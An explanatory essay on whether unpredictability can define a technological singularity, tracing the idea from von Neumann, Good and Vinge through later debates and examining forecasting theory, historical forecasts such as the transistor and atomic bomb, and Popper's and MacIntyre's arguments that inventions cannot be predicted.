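# Has technological progress always been unpredictable, and can unpredictability mark a singularity?

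## How unpredictability became part of the idea of a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future break in history caused by technology. In most versions, people create a superintelligence, which is a machine or altered brain that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. The pace and direction of change would then no longer depend on human thinking. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally (1/x has one at zero). Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws give no usable answer.

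Writers disagree about what defines a singularity. Some define it by the speed of change, others by the arrival of superintelligence, and others as the point beyond which nobody can predict what comes next. One objection to the last definition is that nobody could ever predict technology very well, so unpredictability either marks no particular point or marks one that humanity passed long ago. Whether this objection works depends partly on the record of forecasting and partly on what the people who brought unpredictability into the idea meant by it. The earliest statements of the idea hardly mention unpredictability.

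### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

Histories of the idea usually begin with a sentence from an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

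In that sentence, Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or make any claim about prediction. He describes the end of a way of life, and nothing he wrote rules out an observer knowing quite well what would replace it. Just before that sentence, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might stop being curious about science and turn to entirely different things.

Von Neumann was also a keen forecaster. By Ulam's account, his vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam thought most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were amazingly correct, but his expectation of another calamity soon afterwards proved wrong. Ulam did not connect this way of forecasting with von Neumann's famous sentence about a singularity. Analytic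 continuation breaks down at a singularity, so the sentence could be a remark about where extrapolation stops working, but one line of second-hand conversation is too little evidence to tell.

The idea of a machine that designs better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined teaching an intelligent machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, and Good explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) put the argument in the form that people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.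 Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good mentioned only a narrow limit on foresight. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought a theory of the brain he was developing would partly explain its behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would make all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In 1962 he had declined, for the same reason, to work out how such machines would communicate with one another.

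Good could not foresee the engineering of the later machines, but he was happy to guess about almost everything else. He put the value of the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that the value might be negative because the human race might become redundant. He expected the machines to create social problems and thought they might also solve them. In the earlier essay he offered a date, 1978. His work therefore does not support the claim that nobody can say anything about a world with superintelligence.

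### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the arrival of the machine Good had described, and made unpredictability central to the idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces a 2001 interview in which Vinge traced his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that, soon after machines reached human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

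Vinge published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a short piece that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he wrote that history would reach an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole, and that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". His evidence was about what novelists can convincingly imagine. He wrote that the singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. But a novelist has to fill a world with people, motives and daily life, whereas a forecaster may only need to predict a single number, so the novelist's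 failure does not establish that the forecaster will fail too.

The fullest statement of the idea is *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper that Vinge gave at a NASA symposium ten years later. Vinge (1993) described a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction had felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached it in the near future.

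Vinge thought the future would become unpredictable with the creation of minds greater than human, whether through computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He called this superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it technology would bring only a glut of riches. On that account, unpredictability is a consequence of the singularity. Yet he also treated unpredictability as the whole reason for the name. Elon University's profile of him records his explanation that the word is apt because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The two accounts are easy to conflate, and much of the later confusion arose because Vinge never quite chose between them.

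Vinge later attributed his own idea of unknowability to von Neumann. In 1993 he observed, fairly, that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. In the 2001 interview he went further, and took von Neumann to have said that progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. But Ulam had written that human affairs as we know them could not *continue*, which does not imply that what follows would be unknowable.

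In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be much easier to plan for. Since planning requires some foresight, his view suggests that how far ahead people could see depends on how fast the change comes.

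### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the concept properly examined. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he sent 34 invitations and gathered comments from thirteen people. Vinge responded, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the commentators, found that people meant at least three separate things by "the singularity":

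- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of progress against time looks nearly vertical.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates an intelligence greater than any human one.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which people not only know little about the future but cannot come to know it.

Vinge seemed to believe that progress would become nearly vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the results would be unpredictable, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three claims belonged to the definition of a singularity. If the first two came true but people had foreseen the results fairly well, the definition would determine whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

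Bostrom regarded whether unpredictability is part of the definition of a singularity as a purely verbal question, worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. The question is verbal, but the answer determines what the objection from history can show. If unpredictability is part of the definition, evidence that people can foresee the aftermath would mean that no singularity had occurred, even if the machines and their effects were just as its advocates had described. The same evidence would only correct a mistaken belief about the singularity if unpredictability is not part of the definition. Bostrom preferred to leave it out, and thought it unfortunate that some people had made it a defining feature, because this discouraged them from thinking further.

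Vinge's reply to the commentators was milder than his slogans. He started from two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some time, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Unlike "completely unknowable", this wording makes a comparison. It allows that past advances were also hard to understand, which is the objection from history, but adds that the next one would be harder in kind. Hanson was unimpressed, and concluded in the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

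### Nine meanings and three schools

Writers continued to give "singularity" new meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine from the literature and pointed out that many writers, including Vinge, combine several.

| Meaning | What it refers to |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, with linked economic and social change |
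| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance with artificial minds succeeding humanity |
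| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes how the system works |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time |

Only one row includes unpredictability in its definition. Some of the others come close to assuming predictability. Anyone who knows the S-shaped curve can calculate its inflexion point, and a curve that reaches infinity does so on a definite date. Sandberg remarks, however, that few if any people find infinite progress plausible. He thinks the association with infinity has done some damage because it has led critics to dismiss every version as physically impossible.

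In the table, "prediction horizon" means a supposed point beyond which nobody can predict anything. In the study of forecasting, the term is more useful as a measure of how far ahead a given forecaster can predict a given quantity or event within a stated error. This report uses the second sense from here on. In this sense, the weather and weapons technology both have prediction horizons, and having one does not imply a break in history.

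Sandberg found three main groupings among the nine: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noticing them first. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats them as three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

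The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that people can therefore predict "with fair precision" when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is named after the boundary around a black hole from which no signal escapes. It holds that minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable", because predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart. The Intelligence Explosion school follows Good. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average,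 more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction causes more than one other to split.

Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims tend to conflict. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending the present curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person would be trying to outguess minds that the Event Horizon school says nobody can outguess, and assuming that those minds would not speed up the curve.

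A person can consistently believe that the curves will hold until superintelligence arrives and fail afterwards. Vinge himself reasoned like that. He used the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and he expected prediction to fail after that. But the two ideas cannot both be the definition of a singularity. If technology accelerated enormously over a century along a curve that forecasters had drawn correctly in advance, the first school would count that as a singularity, but it would not be one by the second school's strong standard, because forecasters had predicted it.

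Yudkowsky regards the Event Horizon as the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the term. Vinge's own statements only partly support this, since he considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Later definitions also differ. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones, and he does not mention prediction. But Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes "inherent unpredictability" as the fourth element of its definition.

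This report uses "event horizon thesis" for Vinge's comparative claim that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable in a way that no earlier change was. This version of his view withstands his critics' objections best. It is weaker than the claim that such a world is "absolutely unpredictable", and it can be true or false under any definition of the singularity.

### The historical objection

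People have objected that technology was always unpredictable for about as long as others have defined the singularity by its unpredictability. In July 1998 someone on an internet mailing list called the singularity a prediction horizon. *Re: The Singularity* replied that people in 1798 could not have predicted how 1898 would turn out, nor people in 1898 how 1998 would. But it also conceded that Benjamin Franklin had thought of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which is slight evidence that some technology could be predicted.

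Others placed the singularity in the past. The SF Encyclopedia reports a suggestion that earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted today's life of mobile phones and constant connection. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets already make things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747, so the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. Vinge recalled a listener in 1982 who thought that one gradual version had happened centuries ago. Sullivan and the listener were talking more about superhuman organisation than about failed forecasts, but both views lead to the awkward conclusion that nobody noticed the singularity. In the same 1998 exchange, Michael Lorrey argued instead that the singularity is always in the future, because people's own intelligence grows as they approach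 the horizon, which lets them see further.

Stated as an argument, the historical objection runs:

1. A singularity is the point after which nobody can predict coming technology.
2. Nobody ever could predict coming technology.
3. So the definition picks out no point in history, or one long past.

The argument is valid only if "predict" means the same thing in both premises. If the first premise is about knowing anything at all and the second is about foreseeing particular inventions in detail, the conclusion does not follow. The next section addresses this ambiguity.

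Four sections test premise 2, the claim about history. One covers the philosophical argument that nobody can foresee inventions even in principle, which would make the premise true of every age. Two more cover the accuracy of past forecasts and the parts of technological progress that have followed steady trends. If forecasters have done much better than chance on some things, the premise is too sweeping. The fourth, on AI, covers whether forecasters have found AI progress harder to predict than earlier technology.

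Premise 1 is a definition, and people can define words as they like, but they can still choose a bad definition. The section on growth curves tests it against a rival definition, under which forecasters can date the singularity in advance. The section on minds smarter than ours then examines whether the event horizon thesis offers a better version of the premise, based on a new kind of unpredictability.

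Vinge gave an answer of this sort in 1998, when other participants proposed replacing "singularity" with "horizon". He objected that the word sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, which the human mind had been flexible enough to accommodate. He therefore accepted that earlier ages had horizons too, but thought the coming one would be different in kind. Step 3 depends on whether that difference, or a large enough difference of degree, could single out a moment in history. The section on breaks in technological history addresses that question, and the last section works out what the answers imply for anyone trying to forecast a singularity.

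## What it means for technology to be predictable

According to the historical objection, nobody has ever been able to predict coming technology. Whether that is true depends on what counts as predicting it. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, Alexander Chislenko pointed out that every prediction has an observer who estimates chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. The claim that technology is unpredictable is neither true nor false until someone specifies what is being predicted, who is predicting it, how far ahead and how precisely.

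Whether a forecast came true can depend on how precisely it was worded and how much error is allowed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on its own. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was right if an error of 5 per cent is acceptable and wrong if the limit is 1 per cent. Other forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser notes, what we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users, millions or billions.

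### Horizon, baseline and calibration

To measure a prediction horizon, one first chooses the largest acceptable error, *e*, and how often the forecasts must stay within it, *p*. The horizon is then the longest time *h* such that, for forecasts at every distance up to *h*,

P(|forecast − outcome| ≤ *e*) ≥ *p*

Suppose an engineer forecasts the price of a chip. Up to three years ahead, nine in ten forecasts fall within 10 per cent of the true price, and beyond that fewer do. The engineer's horizon for that price, at that standard of accuracy, is three years. The horizon would probably be longer if errors of 30 per cent were acceptable, and a colleague with better data might have a longer one too. When the forecast is of the date of an event, the error can be the number of months or years between the forecast date and the actual one.

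A long horizon may only show that the target was easy. Anyone can predict, to use Muehlhauser's example, that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years' time. To find out whether a forecaster has added anything, one needs a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change", a straight line through past data, or a random guess. One common measure of skill is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

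A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the simple rule scores 0, and one who does worse than the rule scores below 0. Every question in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments had a fixed list of answers, so a random guesser (the "dart-throwing chimp") would be right half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasting exercises rarely allow such a comparison, so it is hard to tell how difficult their forecasts were.

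Probabilities need another kind of check, because one outcome can seldom show that a probability was wrong. Data & Society's *The Inescapability of Uncertainty* asks what it means to give Hillary Clinton an 80 per cent chance of winning an election. Loosely, it means that she would win about four out of five elections like that one, so her defeat does not refute the forecast. People can check whether a large set of forecasts is well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Good calibration does not prove skill, though. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster can look impressively well calibrated by giving fair coins a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

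### Certainty, degrees and Knightian uncertainty

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, thought that predictability comes in degrees. A few events, such as sunrise, are nearly certain, but most predictions are about events that are less certain. In his view, an event is predictable to some degree whenever people can justify giving unequal probabilities to the possible futures. His example was the 1996 US presidential election. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving that outcome a very high probability.

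Ruling out a possible future also counts as prediction. Nielsen mentions that in 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Their result applies to every future technology, including those nobody can yet describe.

A weakness of Nielsen's account is that whether probabilities are equal depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about fusion power might give equal chances to "a commercial plant by 2050" and "no plant". If they instead split the first possibility into plants that use magnets and plants that use lasers, giving all three possibilities equal chances makes a plant twice as likely as no plant, although they have learned nothing. It is safer to choose a baseline first and then ask whether the evidence justifies moving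 away from it.

Some people will call an event predictable only if a forecaster can be certain of it. By that standard, the 1996 election and nearly all inventions were unpredictable. Premise 2 of the historical objection is then trivially true, since almost everything else about the future is unpredictable too. By Nielsen's standard, premise 2 is almost certainly false, because a forecaster could refute it with a slight, justified advantage over the baseline on one question about technology. To be useful, the premise has to specify how unpredictable technology was, and for which forecasting targets.

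Nielsen later applied the same approach to the singularity itself. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he wrote its probability as a product:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Here A is human-level artificial intelligence within 100 years, C is the singularity, and B is a step between them. The formula holds if C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A. If each of the three factors is one half, the probability of a singularity is one in eight. This calculation covers only whether a singularity will happen, so a person could defend the one in eight while thinking that nobody can predict anything about the world afterward.

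In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. We can calculate the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn down, but an insurer can count past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on an estimate, because the situation is too unlike any other for past cases to be much use.

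Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Businesses can treat risk as an ordinary cost. Champagne makers, for instance, lose a fairly constant share of their bottles to bursting and pass the loss on to their customers. Businesses cannot do this with uncertainty in Knight's sense, because they don't know how large a loss to allow for.

Knight's distinction supports the historical objection better than the demand for certainty does, because an invention may be so unlike earlier ones that a forecaster has no set of similar cases from which to estimate how likely it is. But Knight saw "all gradations" between a uniform group of insurance cases and a wholly unique judgement, and he thought people probably always have some basis for comparison.

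Knight also noticed that people can group cases by forecaster and judge an estimate by how often that person has been right in the same field. Checking calibration does this systematically. Knight would not have accepted that this turns uncertainty into risk, since he thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. A good record in one field may also be a poor guide to another. For example, forecasting elections well for twenty years shows little about how well someone can forecast superintelligence.

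### Five targets and the transistor

Predictions about technology can have at least five kinds of target, and the transistor shows how much these can differ. A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor that amplifies or switches electrical signals. Researchers at Bell Labs, the laboratories of the American telephone company, built the first working one in December 1947, and Bell Labs announced it on 30 June 1948.

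| Target | A question about the transistor |
| --- | --- |
| A performance trend | How quickly will the number of transistors on a chip grow? |
| The date of a named invention | When will a transistor radio go on sale? |
| An invention nobody has named | What new devices will follow from the transistor? |
| The use a technology will find | What will people do with transistors? |
| Social effects | How will transistors change work and daily life? |

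In 1948 forecasters had no trend in transistor performance to extend, because they had only one measurement. The first transistor amplified a signal up to 100 times, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. After manufacturers had been making chips for some years, Moore's law gave forecasters a trend to extend, and the additional data let them predict further ahead. Extending a trend without knowing what causes it is still risky. Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. A later section covers which technologies follow dependable trends and how to calculate the likely error.

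People could name some inventions well before they could date them. Bell Labs was looking for a solid-state amplifier before one existed. William Shockley concentrated on one approach, the field effect, while John Bardeen and Walter Brattain studied the surface of the semiconductor and got a different device to work first, according to IEEE-USA InSight. An informed observer might have given good odds on some such amplifier within a few years without knowing the month or the design. The transistor radio was easier to predict, because Bell Labs demonstrated a radio with transistors in place of tubes when it announced the transistor in 1948. Somebody would probably sell one, but it was much harder to foresee when. The first commercial model came out in 1954, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *Bell Laboratories Demonstrates the First Transistor*.

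People can sometimes predict that an invention will come without being able to say what it will be. Shockley invented the junction transistor five weeks after the first transistor worked, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes his device as more stable and easy to mass-produce. Describing it in early December 1947 would have been very hard, because the transistor it improved on did not yet exist. But once the first transistor worked, a forecaster could reasonably have said that someone would soon find a better version. The next section examines the argument that nobody can ever predict what an invention will be.

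Early forecasts of the transistor's uses mostly described jobs that other devices already did. At the press conference, according to PBS, Bell Labs said the transistor could probably replace the vacuum tube but said little else about its future. The New York Times put the news on page 46 and mentioned "several applications in radio" (quoted by the IT History Society). A 1952 Bell Labs advertisement, reproduced by RF Cafe, describes a plan to use transistors in equipment that finds the best routes for long-distance calls. These forecasts were sensible, and transistors did go into radios and telephone equipment. But none of them was about computers, which became one of the transistor's most important uses.

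A Bell Labs spokesman in 1948 thought that the transistor might have "far-reaching significance in electronics and electrical communication". Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* adds that the technical staff were convinced of its importance, while the popular press was not. The staff were right about the size of the effect, but the spokesman's statement is too vague to score because it contains no date, quantity or probability. Predicting the social effects in detail would have required foreseeing the microchip, the products companies would build with it, and how people would respond to them, and a mistake at any stage would have undermined the predictions that followed.

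A technology's performance can follow a predictable trend even when its uses and social effects are hard to foresee. Steady growth in chip performance therefore doesn't refute someone who argues that technology is unpredictable because newspapers in 1948 failed to foresee the computer age.

### Chislenko's concept horizon

The staff of Bell Labs and the editors of the New York Times judged the same invention in the same week and disagreed about how much it mattered. Chislenko had differences like this in mind when he proposed replacing "singularity" with "concept horizon", meaning the limit of what a particular observer can understand and foresee, which moves as the observer learns. He preferred the phrase because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry, and has an "ever-elusive position". Chislenko thought most people had already reached their horizon, because they had no working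 model of how technology and society change together. He thought large research organisations might one day predict the whole system better than anyone had before.

This makes it unclear whether "unpredictable" describes the world or the forecaster. Knight illustrated the same problem with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are present, so he has to act as if the chance of drawing red were one half. Another knows there are three red balls for every black one and puts the chance at three quarters. Someone who knew every relevant detail of the balls and the hand that draws them might know the colour for certain. Knight thought this reasoning led to an impasse, but he leaned towards the view that some chance is real.

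The atomic bomb is a good test of predictability because secrecy kept most people from knowing about it. On 23 April 1945 Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that the first gun-type bomb, which shoots one piece of uranium into another, would be ready about 1 August. His *Plan of Operations* (Groves, 1945), dated 24 July, gave a range of 1 to 10 August. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the parts reached the Pacific island of Tinian, and the air force received orders to attack as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. An American aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. More than three months ahead, Groves had predicted to within days when the bomb would be ready.

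Hardly anyone outside the project could have done the same. Groves listed seven members of Congress whom President Roosevelt had allowed to learn the project's general purpose, and a voluntary censorship code kept telltale words such as "plutonium" out of the press. But physicists had known since the discovery of uranium fission in 1939 that huge releases of energy might be possible, and the Soviet government had been seeking details of the American work since early 1943. Groves was himself an outsider to the German project. Reports from neutral countries had warned since 1941 that Germany was about to use an atomic bomb, but German secrecy made them hard to assess.

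Groves could therefore predict the date of the American bomb, while most other people could not. But even insiders could not predict everything. Groves had hoped for an implosion bomb, which squeezes a ball of plutonium until it explodes, by the late spring of 1945, but technical problems delayed it. In April he expected an implosion bomb to have the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. The test on 16 July produced about 20,000 tons, and in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Groves, 1945) he called it successful "beyond the most optimistic expectations". *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected 6 megatons and got 15. These forecasters were wrong because they did not understand the physics of their own devices well enough, not because they lacked access to secrets.

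The world also limits what any forecaster can do. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If they doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the prediction horizon by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Unpredictability therefore depends on both the forecaster, whose instruments determine the size of the first error, and the system, which determines how fast that error grows, and some things are unpredictable for every forecaster.

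Anyone who defines a singularity by unpredictability must say whose predictions they mean. If the predictions of ordinary newspaper readers count, the atomic bomb brought a singularity in August 1945, and history contains many others. To pick out one moment, the definition would have to refer to what the best-informed people alive can predict. In 1998, Damien Sullivan took the claim to mean that even the people causing the singularity would be unable to follow it as it happened, and he found that implausible.

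## The argument that inventions cannot be predicted in principle

Some philosophers think that nobody, however well informed, can foresee an invention, because of what an invention is. If they are right, premise 2 of the historical objection needs no support from the record of past forecasts. The best-known argument for this view comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science attacking Marxism and other grand theories of history. Later writers applied it to science and technology more widely.

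### Popper's five steps

Popper used the word "historicism" for the view that history develops according to laws from which a scientist could predict its later stages. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted it in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
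3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at such a science.

The first two steps are premises, and Popper derives the rest from them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. His forecast failed because of new knowledge, but English farming had been improving for generations when he wrote, so he could have allowed for further improvement without knowing what form it would take.

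The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper supports it with one remark, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of what was known in 1957.

Popper also accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as new knowledge affects them. New knowledge will have very little effect on how many aircraft factories deliver next year, but it may greatly affect the kinds of aircraft people fly in a century.

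### Is the second premise true by definition?

Peter Urbach challenged Popper's whole case in a 1978 paper, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* The simplest objection to step 2, made in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, is that Popper has made it true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. A professor might similarly tell students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows the answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

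To get from the definition to a conclusion about history, Popper must also claim that important discoveries lie ahead which nobody now anticipates. A Mises Wire article calls this very likely, since it has always been so in the past. But then the argument is no longer purely logical, because it extrapolates the growth of knowledge from history, and Popper said nobody could predict that growth. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against several critics in 2004, but he concluded that the argument depends on a weak form of historicism.

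Popper's remark also overlooks the difference between being able to describe something and knowing that it is true. In 1964 Peter Higgs pointed out that a theory of how particles get their mass implied a new particle. Over the following decades, physicists worked out how the particle would behave in enough detail to plan and build a machine partly to look for it, though nobody knew that it existed until CERN announced its discovery in July 2012.

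A defender of Popper can reply that the real advance was the idea of 1964, and that nobody in 1950 could have predicted it. This reply is fair, and it narrows step 2 from new knowledge in general to ideas that nobody has yet had.

### A predictor that cannot predict itself

Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a logical proof, but said he had a proof elsewhere. He published versions of it in 1950 and in *The Open Universe* (1982). Popper concluded that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He thought this also applied to groups of predictors, so a whole society could not predict its own future knowledge.

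A computer that tries to predict today the answer it will reach tomorrow has to reproduce all the calculations it will do before then, including the one it is doing now. If it finishes early, it has the answer today and no longer has anything to predict.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) divides Popper's 1950 case into three arguments and finds none of them fully convincing. Two depend on the predictor's limited capacity, since it cannot describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. The other uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, which imply that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper asked whether a computer could predict now if it would later be able to answer such a question about the information it then held. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could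 build a perfectly predictable computer that responds to mathematical questions with an error message.

Others have been more favourable to the argument. In *The Open Universe*, a piece in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith called it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future. Takács goes much further, arguing that a paradox of self-prediction makes scientific determinism self-contradictory.

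Rummens and Cuypers defend a cleaner result, which they credit to earlier work by several authors. One system must write down a prediction *P* of whether another system will choose 0 or 1. The second system sees the prediction and always does the opposite. If *A* is its action, a correct prediction requires

*P* = *A*

but the second system makes sure that

*A* = not-*P*

so the predictor has to solve *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. More knowledge or computing power does not help. The predictor may even know exactly what will happen. If it always writes 0 when it finds no solution, it can work out that the other system will choose 1, but it cannot write 1 without making that wrong as well.

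This proves that no predictor inside the world can predict everything in it, even if the world is deterministic. An observer outside the world, whose predictions never reach anyone inside, would not face this problem. But the proof has little to do with inventions. Choosing between 0 and 1 requires no new idea, and a forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret.

People sometimes act to defeat a forecast they have read. McDonough suggests that Marx helped to falsify his own predictions by publishing them, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of their system and correct them. A laboratory that reads a forecast of its rival's success might work harder and win. Still, most inventors are not trying to prove forecasters wrong. The fact that a forecaster must sometimes fail does not mean that the forecaster usually fails.

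The outsider can be another person who already knows about the invention. Bell Labs kept its transistor secret for about six months. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working in Paris, independently developed a very similar device. That spring, someone at Bell Labs could have described the device precisely and given good reasons to expect another laboratory to find it soon. Popper's extension of his argument to whole societies deals with this case by treating humanity as a single predictor, which already had the transistor. Before an idea has appeared anywhere, no human outsider knows it and can predict it in this way.

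### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes, with difficulty, a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the speaker has just invented it by describing it.

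MacIntyre argues that predicting a radically new invention is incoherent. To predict an invention, a person must say what it is, and saying what a radically new thing is amounts to inventing it. Anyone who made the prediction would therefore have already invented the thing.

MacIntyre considered the obvious objection that people have imagined inventions before they existed. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines and submarines before anyone had built practical ones, and the myth of Icarus is far older. MacIntyre replied that a flying machine is not radically new to anyone who knows about birds and machines, because it only combines concepts they already have. He added that Verne was foretelling, as the legendary prophetess Mother Shipton supposedly did, whereas MacIntyre's claim was about predictions with rational grounds.

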